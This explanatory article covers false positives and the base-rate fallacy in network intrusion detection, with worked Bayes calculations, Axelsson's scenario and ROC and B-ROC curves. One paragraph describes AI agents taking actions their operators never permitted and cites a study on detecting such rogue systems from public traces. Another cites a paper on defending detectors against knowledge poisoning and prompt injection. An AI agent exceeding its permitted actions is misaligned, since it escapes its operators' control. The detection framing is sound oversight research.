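# The base-rate problem and false positives in network anomaly detection

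## How a network detector turns traffic into alarms

Network intrusion detection is the automated search of network traffic for signs of break-ins, misuse and other activity that the network's owner has not permitted. The field dates from about 1980. An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a link, examines it piece by piece and raises an alarm when a piece looks wrong. Network anomaly detection is the branch that flags traffic because it differs from normal traffic rather than because it resembles known attacks. Its oldest difficulty is the false positive, an alarm about something harmless. Nearly all traffic on most networks is harmless, so a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of it can still raise more false alarms than real ones. Specialists call this the base-rate problem, after the base rate, which is the share of all events that are of the kind the detector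 is meant to find.

### From packets to an alarm

Computers send data across a network in packets, small blocks that carry a header with addresses and, usually, some content. Even a trivial exchange takes several packets. The manual page for *conn.log*, the connection log of the open-source network monitor Zeek, describes one from 5 June 2020, in which a computer on a private network requested a web server's front page. The exchange took a quarter of a second and ten packets, six from the computer and four from the server. The computer sent 77 bytes of content and received 295.

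Before a detector analyzes packets, software at an observation point, such as a router port or a probe on a cable, usually groups them into flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the Internet standard for transmitting flow data, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time and have properties in common. Traditionally, there are five such properties: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that identify the program at each end) and the transport protocol. A flow defined this way covers one direction of a conversation. Zeek joins the two directions in a single flow record. For the web request, that record holds the addresses and ports, the start time, the duration, the packets and bytes sent each way, and a code meaning that both sides closed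 the connection normally, but not the page itself. Flow records and the logs that computers keep of their own activity together make up a network's telemetry.

The next step turns the record into features, numbers that a program can compare across millions of flows. Some need only division. In the example, the outgoing packets averaged 66 bytes and the incoming ones 128, and the server returned almost four bytes of content for each byte it received. Standard tools compute more than 80 features per flow, including packet lengths, gaps between packets and counts of control flags, according to *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026). In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) extracted 83 features, discarded the six that identify the connection (its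 number, addresses, ports and time) and rescaled the other 77. Without the identifiers, a model cannot rely on memorizing which addresses launched attacks in its training data. Using the full set of features delays detection, because it exists only once the flow has ended.

The detector computes a score from the features. Anomaly detectors of the kind that *IDSForge* (2026) describes train only on harmless flows. One common design compresses each flow's features, rebuilds them, and uses the size of the error as the score. The model has seen only harmless traffic, so it rebuilds familiar flows well and strange ones badly. Someone must then choose a threshold. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) defines a detector as a score function *s* and a threshold *τ*, with an alarm whenever *s* ≥ *τ*.

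The event a detector judges can be a flow, a log record, a computer's activity over a day, or a whole network's activity over a day. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), still the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a network where web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the Internet border during working hours. The detector compares today's share with that figure and alerts an administrator when the gap is large enough.

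### Signatures and anomalies

The web request above has an ordinary flow record, but it sets off an alarm on many networks because of the content of the server's reply, a single line beginning "uid=0(root)". A Unix computer prints this when someone logged in as root, the administrator account with full control of the machine, runs a command to check which account is in use. Intruders who have just taken over a machine run that command to see how much access they have, so a long-standing rule for Suricata, an open-source detector, raises an alert on any traffic containing those characters. In this case nobody had broken in. According to Zeek's manual, the server hosts the line so that administrators can check whether their detectors work.

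A signature detector is a collection of such rules, each describing a known attack behavior. In their survey *Network Intrusion Detection*, Feng and Sakurai (2025) list signature detectors among the most widely deployed and report that they are highly accurate and raise few false alarms on known threats. The root rule is a crude example. Another detector, Snort, has a version of it, and according to Snort's own notes, a match may come from a successful break-in or from a legitimate remote session. In *ATTACK RESPONSES id check returned root*, a post to Snort's mailing list, McCammon (2002) reported that when he had caught the rule firing, the cause was usually someone reading a Unix tutorial on the web.

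The larger weakness of signatures is missed detections. Scarfone and Mell describe a rule that looks for an attachment named "freepics.exe" and misses "freepics2.exe". Careful rule-writing only partly solves this problem. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) had 60 workshop participants and three professionals write Suricata rules from samples of malicious and harmless traffic, then tested the rules on unseen samples, many of them newer and more complex. The rule writers had trouble covering the unseen cases, and experience made surprisingly little difference. One task was to detect web servers that expose their configuration through a page usually called "phpinfo". A rule that searches the request for that name misses the same page under another name; a better rule searches the server's response for the page's title. Neither rule works if the sensor can search only encrypted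 content.

In *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), Suricata ran with 50,010 current rules against replayed traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and raised no alerts. Signature detection does require prior knowledge of the threat, as the paper argues from this result. But the recording dates from 2011 and the botnet was already known, so the test shows more about the gaps in one rule set than about new attacks.

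Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes anomaly detection as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. The detector compares activity with ordinary traffic, which every network has in abundance, so it doesn't need a previous example of the attack. If a computer with new malware on it begins to send large quantities of e-mail, the change is visible even if nobody has identified the malware. Only anomaly detection offers a prospect of catching new attacks, because people can write a signature only for an attack they have seen or imagined in enough detail to describe.

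An anomaly detector can catch new activity only if it is unusual in some feature that the detector measures. An intruder who uses a stolen password at the usual hours to open the usual files may not stand out. If the ten packets above had come from an intruder's session, the flow record could have been identical. Defining normal is also hard. If the break-in came before the training period, the detector can learn the intruder's activity as normal, and a detector that keeps updating can absorb changes that an intruder makes gradually. An anomaly alarm tells the analyst only that a flow was odd, so the analyst has to find out why. Most products combine the two methods, as researchers were already proposing in 1988.

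Such detectors also attract outside observers of AI because they can catch unfamiliar behaviour. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, and it may take some that neither its operator nor the owner of the system it uses has permitted. An operator who discovers this may prefer not to report it, for fear of lawsuits or regulators, and a government with its own agents may have stronger reasons to keep quiet. But an agent that works across a network leaves traces on machines its operator does not control. The server at the far end logs the connection, and the networks in between may keep flow records, and neither needs anyone's consent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how observers could use open-source intelligence, meaning evidence from publicly available sources, to detect an AI system acting outside its authorised limits. Its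 framework of behavioural signs had not yet been tested against real rogue behaviour, and the study puts such a test first among the tasks for future research.

### The four outcomes

With any method, an event is either what the detector is meant to find or harmless, and the detector either raises an alarm or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. A small experiment in *Closing the Loop* (2026) illustrates them. It tested a system that monitors connected devices and cuts a device off from the network when its behaviour looks like an attack. The test covered 137 stretches of harmless traffic, about a minute each, and 118 stretches with an attack under way. The counts below are calculated from the rates the paper reports.

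| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 115 (true positives) | 3 (false negatives) | 118 |
| Harmless | 4 (false positives) | 133 (true negatives) | 137 |
| Total | 119 | 136 | 255 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 115 of 118, or 97.5%. The false positive rate is the share of *harmless events* that raise an alarm, here 4 of 137, or 2.9%. People often confuse it with the share of alarms that are false, which in this table is 4 of 119. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 115 of 119, or 96.6%. Axelsson calls it the Bayesian detection rate because it can be calculated from the other figures using Bayes' theorem.

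The base rate in this test is 118 of 255, or 46%, which results from how the experiment was set up. If the researchers had recorded harmless traffic for a week instead of about two hours, the detection rate and the false positive rate could have stayed the same, since each is calculated from a single row of the table. But the precision would have changed, because it combines counts from different rows.

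Accuracy, the share of all events that the detector judges correctly, is a poor guide when harmless events far outnumber attacks. Apurba and colleagues used a collection of 3.5 million flows, of which 97.47% were harmless. They point out that a program that labels every flow harmless would be 97.47% accurate on it while detecting no attacks.

### Moving the threshold

The four counts come from one threshold setting. In the table below, the middle row repeats the measured result. The other rows are invented to show how a lower and a higher threshold would change the counts for the same 255 events.

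| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (invented) | 117 | 1 | 14 | 99.2% | 10.2% | 89.3% |
| As measured | 115 | 3 | 4 | 97.5% | 2.9% | 96.6% |
| Higher (invented) | 106 | 12 | 1 | 89.8% | 0.7% | 99.1% |

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms. Some of the added alarms are attacks that the detector would otherwise have missed, and the rest are false. The number of false alarms added for each extra attack caught depends on how well the score separates attacks from harmless traffic. The usual measure of this separation is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. *Closing the Loop* reports an area of 0.9964, so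 of the 16,166 possible pairs of one attack and one harmless stretch, only about 58 are in the wrong order. Separation this good is not typical. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026), false alarms on cloud-computing telemetry rose sharply as the threshold came down.

A better score can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, which changing the threshold cannot do. It is not always obvious whether a detector's error rates changed because the score improved or because the threshold in effect moved. *Improving Network Anomaly Detection via Choquet-Integral-Based Feature Aggregation* (2026) tested classifiers that wrongly flagged 17% of harmless traffic and missed 1% of attacks. With one extra feature, a combination of the existing ones, they wrongly flagged 3% of harmless traffic and missed 7% of attacks. The new feature may have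 improved the score, or it may have done little more than a higher threshold would, and these error rates are not enough to tell which.

Where to put the threshold depends on what an alarm sets in motion. *Closing the Loop* has a cautious setting because each alarm disconnects a device without asking anyone. Many organisations go the other way, according to Scarfone and Mell: they accept more false alarms in order to miss less, and pay for it in analysts' time. The framework for explainable DDoS detection makes the choice explicit by fixing a ceiling *β* on the false positive rate and then looking for the score and threshold that catch the most:

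maximise the detection rate over *s* and *τ*, subject to false positive rate ≤ *β*.

Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson formulation. The ceiling limits the share of harmless events that raise alarms, rather than their number. On a network with ten million harmless flows a day, a ceiling of 0.1% allows up to ten thousand false alarms a day.

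## Why most alarms are false when the target is rare

An analyst deciding how far to trust an alarm needs to know how many real attacks the detector catches for each false alarm. That ratio depends on both how good the detector is and how common attacks are, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation.

### Bayes' theorem applied to alarms

Suppose a detector judges *N* events. Let π be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then πN events are real cases, and the detector raises alarms on dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N events are harmless, and it raises alarms on f(1 − π)N of those. Precision, *P*, is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms. *N* cancels, which leaves

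P = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

In the *Closing the Loop* test, *d* was 97.5%, *f* was 2.9% and π was 46%. The formula gives a precision of 96.6%, which matches the result from counting the alarms. If only one stretch of traffic in 1,000 had contained an attack, a detector with the same error rates would have had a precision of 3.2%, or about 30 false alarms for each real one.

Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives a second form of the theorem, in odds:

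P / (1 − P) = (d / f) × π / (1 − π).

The last factor is the odds that an event is a real case before the detector is applied. The ratio d/f is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, or how many times more likely an alarm is for a real case than for a harmless one. It is about 33 for the detector in *Closing the Loop*, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 33, whatever they were before. Nearly even odds rise to 29 to 1 in favour of an attack, while odds of 1 to 999 rise only to about 1 to 30.

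People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test alone and ignore how rare the target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that gives the right answer for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson, who took the idea from work on forecasting rain and earthquakes, which are also rare events, says the answer surprised him too. Security specialists still make this mistake. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands whose developers got far more false positives than they expected and only later traced them to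 the base rate.

A designer usually starts from the other end, with a precision that the analysts need, and wants to know what false positive rate would deliver it. Solving the formula for *f* gives

f = dπ(1 − P) / (P(1 − π)).

The table applies it to a detector that catches 70% of real cases.

| Base rate | Highest *f* for 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
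| 1 in 100 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 141 | 1 in 1,270 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 159 | 1 in 1,430 | 1 in 12,800 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 643,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 159,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 12.9 million |

When the target is rare, the base rate π is small and 1 − π is almost 1, so the highest false positive rate that still achieves a given precision shrinks in proportion to π. For half of all alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be slightly lower than the base rate. Raising precision from 50% to 90% requires cutting that rate to a ninth.

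### Axelsson's small network

The best-known application of this arithmetic to computer security is a thought experiment that Axelsson (1999) set out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging something a user or program did. Intruders make one or two attempts a day. Using an earlier study of the traces break-ins leave in system logs, he estimated that an average intrusion affects ten records. Two intrusions a day would therefore affect 20 of the million records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

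He treated ten records as one event, so the detector makes 100,000 judgements a day, two of which concern real intrusions. The table shows the precision at several detection rates, given his base rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | *d* = 100% | *d* = 70% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 91% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 50% | 17% |
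| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% | 0.2% |

At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of two thirds, and one that catches a more realistic 70% has a precision of 58%. At 1 in 1,000, even a detector that never misses raises 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones, a precision of about 2%. One person could perhaps still check 102 alarms in a day, but Axelsson worried that an officer who finds 50 false alarms for each real one would soon stop checking them.

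The detection rate has little influence on these figures. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, doubling the detection rate from 50% to 100% raises precision from 50% to 67%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold raises it from 50% to 91%. The two rates count equally in the odds formula, so doubling *d* has the same effect as halving *f*. But a detector that already catches half of all intrusions can at most double its detection rate, whereas its false positive rate may be able to fall a thousandfold. *d* makes a large difference to precision only for detectors that miss nearly everything, as in the last column. The detection rate still determines how many intrusions get through, and a designer who cared only about precision would end up with a detector that hardly ever raises an alarm.

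The absence of an alarm is nearly always correct simply because harmful events are so rare. With a base rate of 2 in 100,000, an event that raises no alarm is harmless at least 99.998% of the time, even if the detector is switched off. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

### How published detectors compared

In his 2000 article, Axelsson used the scenario to set a requirement, a detection rate of at least 70% with a false positive rate of no more than 1 in 100,000, and compared it with test results from the three studies he could find. The largest was MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 evaluation of signature detectors on simulated traffic, run for the US defence research agency DARPA. Warrender and colleagues had tested six methods on the system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system) of nine Unix programs. Helman and Liepins's 1993 study was the only one Axelsson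 counted as a test of anomaly detection, and it covered two detectors, both based on simple statistics of past behaviour. Where a study gave a range of results, Axelsson used the best.

Both anomaly detectors and two of the DARPA systems had false positive rates at least ten times the requirement. Some detectors had rates up to a thousand times the requirement and still caught less than 70% of intrusions. In Axelsson's scenario, their precision would have been between 0.15% and 15%. The best DARPA system, which the evaluators did not name, and two of the system-call methods came close to the requirement. He concluded that anomaly detection might still need much improvement and that the results for signature-based detection were less clear.

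There is little evidence for this contrast. It comes from comparing two anomaly detectors from a single study with signature detectors tested on artificial traffic, which Axelsson could not examine because of US export restrictions. The system-call methods also complicate the contrast, because they learned which short sequences of calls were normal, as an anomaly detector does. Their task was easier, though, because each monitored one program, whose behaviour varies much less than that of a network full of people.

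Axelsson acknowledged the limits of his scenario. He assumed the base rate, which he called subjective. His model had only one kind of intrusion, and each intrusion left ten records, whereas an intruder who used a stolen account for weeks would leave far more. He also wrote that proving that detectors cannot meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they can. His scenario still shows that if intrusions are about as rare as he assumed, a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent in a test report, is a hundred times too high.

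Real alarm queues suggest that his guess about rarity was not exaggerated. Yang and colleagues, cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at a security operations centre, where an organisation's analysts handle alarms. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or between two and 13 a day. A further 27% were attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason. The queue's precision therefore depends on what the detector is supposed to find. It is one in 10,000 if the target is a successful attack, and more than one in four if failed attempts count as well.

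Published false positive rates have not fallen much. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) put the rate at around 1% for most machine-learning detectors and 0.1% for the rare exception. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) set false positive ceilings of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% for a detector of attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic. Unusually, the paper also reports precision and false alerts per hour at a realistic attack rate.

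Comparing such figures requires care because researchers define the same terms differently. Erbacher found that "false alarm rate" meant the share of harmless events that raise alarms in some papers, the share of alarms that are false in others, and the share of attacks that the detector misses in still others. "Detection rate" sometimes meant precision. One survey compared the detection rates of three papers without mentioning that each was calculated with a different formula. Putting the wrong quantity into Bayes' theorem can change the answer by orders of magnitude.

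A very low false positive rate is also hard to verify. Alemayehu and colleagues point out that if engineers set the threshold so that the share of harmless test events above it exactly equals the permitted limit, the true false positive rate will exceed that limit about half the time because of sampling chance. With 20,000 independent harmless events and a limit of 1%, they would have to allow 176 false alarms in the test instead of 200 to be 95% sure of staying below the limit. For Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000, the same reasoning requires about 300,000 independent harmless events with no false alarms. His hypothetical network would produce that many events in three days, but neighbouring events on a network resemble one another, so the effective number is smaller. Someone would also have to be certain that none of the events was an intrusion.

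### What counts as one event

DARPA set a goal of a 0.1% false alarm rate for the systems in its evaluation. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique of that evaluation, McHugh asked the agency to specify what the 0.1% was a percentage of. Both the base rate and the false positive rate depend on the unit that the detector judges.

In an invented example, a network of 1,000 computers produces ten million flows a day. Ten intrusions occur over 100 days. Each affects one computer for one day and consists of ten flows, seven of which the detector flags. The detector also flags 1,000 harmless flows a day, spread over 50 uninvolved computers.

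| Unit | Base rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 1 in 10 million | 70% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| One computer for one day | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Whole network for one day | 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

All three rows describe the same detector and the same alarms. A vendor could accurately advertise a false positive rate of 0.01%, and a critic could rightly object that the detector raises an alarm every day, so its daily verdict is worthless. The precision also differs, because one real intrusion sets off seven alarms when counted by flow but only one when counted by computer. For the analysts, the useful description is that they must check 50 harmless computers a day to find one intrusion every ten days.

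The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between detectors. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, built a crude detector that looked at every program run on a machine. Another team had built a more sophisticated detector and tested it only on the four programs that the attackers had targeted. The crude detector raised more false alarms but had a lower false positive rate, because its false alarms were divided by the number of harmless runs of all programs. Anyone who missed this when comparing the two curves could conclude that the crude detector was better.

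Critics raised a similar objection to Axelsson's scenario. A detector can first discard traffic that could not contain the attack it looks for, such as everything in the wrong protocol, and a higher false positive rate is then tolerable on the remainder. McHugh partly accepted this. Because the first step makes almost no errors, the number of false alarms can be acceptable if few packets are left to examine. However, this does not make the detectors that fell short adequate, because discarding harmless events raises the base rate among the remaining events but the same odds formula still applies.

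Erbacher's calculation exaggerates the problem because it counts packets rather than connections. He took the traffic entering a campus network in 2011, 2.5 terabytes a day or about 120 million packets an hour, and applied a false positive rate of 0.37% to each packet, which gives 443,000 false positives an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the campus would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. But an analyst who has dismissed one packet of a connection has usually dismissed them all. If an average connection has ten packets, as in Zeek's example of a web request, the same rate applied to connections gives about 44,000 false alarms an hour, still far too many to review. For comparison, Erbacher cites a survey of large companies in which 37% of security executives reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour.

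Counts of true and false alarms per day are therefore safer to compare than rates, as long as the amount of traffic is also reported. The Lincoln Laboratory team reported false alarms per day, but McHugh objected that readers could not apply the figure to another network. The test traffic ran at tens of kilobits per second, and at the megabit rates of a real network the same detectors might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms. He traced the practice of counting false alarms per unit of time to speech recognition, where military customers of word-spotting machines wanted to know how many alarms an operator would have to handle. People speak at roughly the same speed, so hourly rates can be compared across recordings, but one network can be thousands of times busier than another.

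### Why ROC curves hide the problem

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The detection rate is calculated only from attacks and the false positive rate only from harmless events, so the proportion of attacks does not affect the curve. This is useful for studying a detector in isolation, but it also means the curve looks the same whether one event in two is an attack or one in a million.

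*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) plots one detector's scores in two ways, using artificial data with one real case for every 100 harmless ones. The ROC curve looks excellent because it passes through a detection rate of 99% at a false positive rate of 1%. At that setting, however, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. The second plot, a precision-recall curve, makes this visible by showing precision against recall, another name for the detection rate, as the threshold changes.

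On a ROC plot whose axis runs from 0 to 1, false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.5% are almost the same point. Cárdenas and colleagues ask whether a reader could tell from such a curve if one is much better than the other. With a detection rate of 70% and the DARPA data's base rate of 6.52 in 100,000, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives a precision of 4.4%, or about 22 false alarms per real one. A rate of 0.5% gives a precision of 0.9%, or about 110 false alarms per real one.

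A precision-recall curve is valid only for the base rate of the data used to plot it. At Axelsson's base rate, the setting with 99 real alarms to 100 false ones would have a precision of 0.2%. The proportions in common test collections are very different from those on a working network. According to *BARS* (2026), harmless events outnumber attacks by only 4.7 to 1 in the popular CICIDS2017 set. Attacks outnumber harmless events by 2 to 1 in UNSW-NB15 and by 370 to 1 in CICDDoS2019. A program that flagged everything in CICDDoS2019 would have a precision of 99.7%.

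Arp and colleagues give this warning themselves, and for test data with too many attacks they recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four outcomes. But with *d* and *f* fixed, this coefficient also falls towards zero as attacks become rarer. A single precision figure is just as hard to apply to another setting. In *HIDBench* (2026), which tested language models as detectors of intrusions on individual computers, average precision fell from 84% on one recording to 24% on its counterpart in a later collection, and from 78% to 7% on another pair. Without the two error rates and the base rate for each recording, a reader cannot tell how much of the fall comes from rarer attacks and how much from ones that are harder to detect.

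Researchers know about the base-rate problem but still publish results that ignore it. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures. They judged that 10% ignored the base rate entirely when interpreting results. Of the authors who answered their survey, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is common in security papers, and 46% thought it was easy to avoid.

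### Measures that include the base rate

In 2006 Gu and colleagues proposed a single number, the intrusion detection capability, that depends on *d*, *f* and π together. It comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty as entropy. Let *I* stand for whether an event is an intrusion and *A* for whether the detector raises an alarm. The entropy H(I) is the uncertainty about an event before the detector has judged it, and the mutual information I(I;A) is the amount by which the detector's output reduces that uncertainty on average. The measure is the ratio of the two:

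C = I(I;A) / H(I).

*C* is 0 for a detector whose alarms are unrelated to intrusions and 1 for a perfect detector. Both terms in *C* depend on the base rate. An operator can calculate *C* for every threshold and choose the threshold with the highest value.

Cárdenas and colleagues calculated *C*, Gu and colleagues' measure of how much a detector reduces uncertainty about attacks, for a detector from the 1998 DARPA evaluation. The highest value was 0.4565, at a detection rate of 67.5% and a false positive rate of 2.76 in 10,000. By Bayes' theorem, the precision at that setting is about 14%. At the 66,000 events a day that the evaluation assumed, this means roughly three real alarms and 18 false ones. An operator might well find that acceptable, but couldn't work it out from the value of *C* alone. The main criticism Cárdenas and colleagues make is that few people can translate a reduction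 in uncertainty into alarms and missed attacks. Gu and colleagues had wanted a measure free of subjective judgements about cost, but Cárdenas and colleagues showed that choosing the threshold by *C* still assigns costs. At the best setting for this detector, an operator who chooses this way unknowingly treats a missed attack as 72 times as costly as a false alarm.

Their alternative keeps the quantities that an operator understands. It plots the detection rate against precision, as a precision-recall curve does, but with a separate curve for each of several base rates. They called it the intrusion detection operating characteristic. Cardenas and Baras (2006), in *B-ROC Curves for the Assessment of Classifiers over Imbalanced Data Sets*, presented it under the name by which it is better known, the Bayesian ROC or B-ROC curve. The curves need no new experiment. They follow from the ROC curve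 and Bayes' theorem, so anyone can draw them for a detector whose two error rates are known. For the DARPA detector at the setting above, they pass through these points:

| Base rate | Precision at *d* = 67.5% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% |

Operators usually don't know the base rate, so it is useful to draw curves for several possible values. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that, for new kinds of attack, someone may have to estimate the base rate of attacks that nobody has yet identified. A range is easier to defend than a single number, but a wide one may not be much help. In the table, most of the detector's alarms are correct when one event in 1,000 is an attack, but almost all are false when the rate is one in 100,000.

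Attackers can also change all three quantities by choosing how often to attack, sending harmless packets designed to raise alarms, and changing their methods to avoid detection. Cárdenas and colleagues tested the effects with their crude detector, which raised an alarm whenever a program started with an unusually long input, a sign of one common type of attack. Two weeks of the DARPA data contained 81,108 program runs, 13 of them attacks. With the limit set at 399 characters, the detector caught all 13 attacks and raised about 23 false alarms, while at 773 it caught ten and raised no false alarms.

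They then applied the same settings to three other weeks. In those weeks, ordinary tools such as grep, which searches text, ran with inputs longer than the 773-character limit, a larger share of the attacks stayed below it, and the base rate was less than half what it had been. The B-ROC curves from the first two weeks had been far too optimistic. The researchers redrew them assuming that 10% of attacks would evade the detector and that a few more harmless runs would set it off, and the new curves came much closer to the results from those three weeks.

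## Why normal traffic is hard to define

The formula for precision treats the false positive rate *f* as fixed, but on a working network *f* changes whenever harmless activity changes, as Cárdenas and colleagues found with their crude detector. An anomaly detector needs a model of normal activity that is complete and stays correct.

The idea that a picture of normal activity would expose intruders comes from Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning reasoned that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use should reveal security violations. She was writing about a single computer, where a program could summarise users' habits in statistical profiles. She left open whether a detector could tell anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes, and whether most intrusions would show up as anomalies at all. In *Challenging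 the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), Gates and Taylor complained that researchers had since applied her premise to whole networks without answering either question.

### Harmless oddities and ordinary-looking attacks

Many network anomalies have harmless causes. A 1990 study cited by Gates and Taylor attributed anomalies on a computer science department's network to a flood of broadcast messages, a machine that kept transmitting, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. In 1992 Bellovin traced odd packets to faulty routers and servers. By 2005 Lakhina and colleagues could recognise eight classes of anomaly, only four of which were potentially hostile: denial-of-service attacks, worms and two kinds of scan. The harmless classes included equipment outages, very large transfers between two computers, and flash crowds, in which many people visit one site at once.

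Routine software downloads can also resemble an attack. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reproduces a Suricata rule that flags a download when the program has a very short file name and the computer did not follow a link to it, as is often the case with malware. Anti-virus software downloads files in much the same way, so the rule has exceptions for Bitdefender, Kaspersky and Sophos.

Such alarms can number in the millions. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) obtained about five weeks of Suricata alerts from the network of an educational institution. There were 24.5 million alerts, or roughly 500 a day for each of about 1,300 computers, and none related to a security incident. The operations centre counted only successful attacks as incidents, so some alerts may have correctly reported failed attacks.

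Attacks can also look normal. Tan and colleagues studied how an intruder can find the blind spots of a detector on a single computer and alter an attack to fit them. They expected the method to work against network detectors too. Other attackers don't need to hide, because their activity is so common that it is part of the normal background traffic. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory logged about eight million such connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections.

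Gates and Taylor concluded from such counts that attacks are not rare. Scanning is still so common that Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026, *CESNET-TimeSeries26*) removed it from a long record of traffic on a Czech network to keep it from dominating the flows. This is a serious problem for detectors that cluster traffic and treat the smallest clusters as attacks, since scans form some of the largest. But the base-rate problem remains for successful attacks, which are usually what an analyst most needs to find. They made up only 0.01% of the alerts that Yang and colleagues counted.

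If attacks are part of the background, clean training data is hard to get. Someone has to remove the scans and worms from live traffic before a detector learns from it, and NATE's developers reported that this took a great deal of screening for their early detector. Barbará and colleagues automated the job by keeping only connections that fitted patterns found on three different days. They assumed that attacks would not persist that long, but an infected computer that contacts its controller every day could pass the filter.

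What counts as harmful depends on the network owner's policy, so even perfect data would not be enough to define it. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military network may forbid and a university may regard as ordinary. An alarm triggered by file sharing would then be correct on the military network but a false positive at the university.

### Sommer and Paxson's explanation

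By 2010, researchers had worked on anomaly detection for more than two decades and machine learning had succeeded in many other fields, yet almost all deployed network detectors relied on descriptions of known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why. The title refers to the assumption that a program trained on examples of one class can treat everything else as the opposite class, which is safe only if the examples cover every case.

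Sommer and Paxson's central argument is that learning programs are better at recognising things similar to what they have seen than at finding things that are new. A shop's recommendation program has many examples of products that people buy together, and a spam filter has examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector has examples of almost nothing but normal traffic, so it needs a complete model of normal traffic, and any gap in the model can cause false alarms. They concluded that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known attacks, although the main attraction of anomaly detection is that it might find unknown ones. However, a large, sudden change stands out even against a crude model, whereas detecting a quiet intrusion requires a much better one.

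Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. A customer who sees a poor recommendation keeps shopping. A spam filter can let some spam through with little harm, although losing an important message is more serious. But a missed attack can do serious damage, and a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Mistakes are also easier to catch and correct in other fields. A spelling checker can clean up scanned text, and a reader can see at a glance that a translation has gone wrong, but verifying an intrusion takes an investigation.

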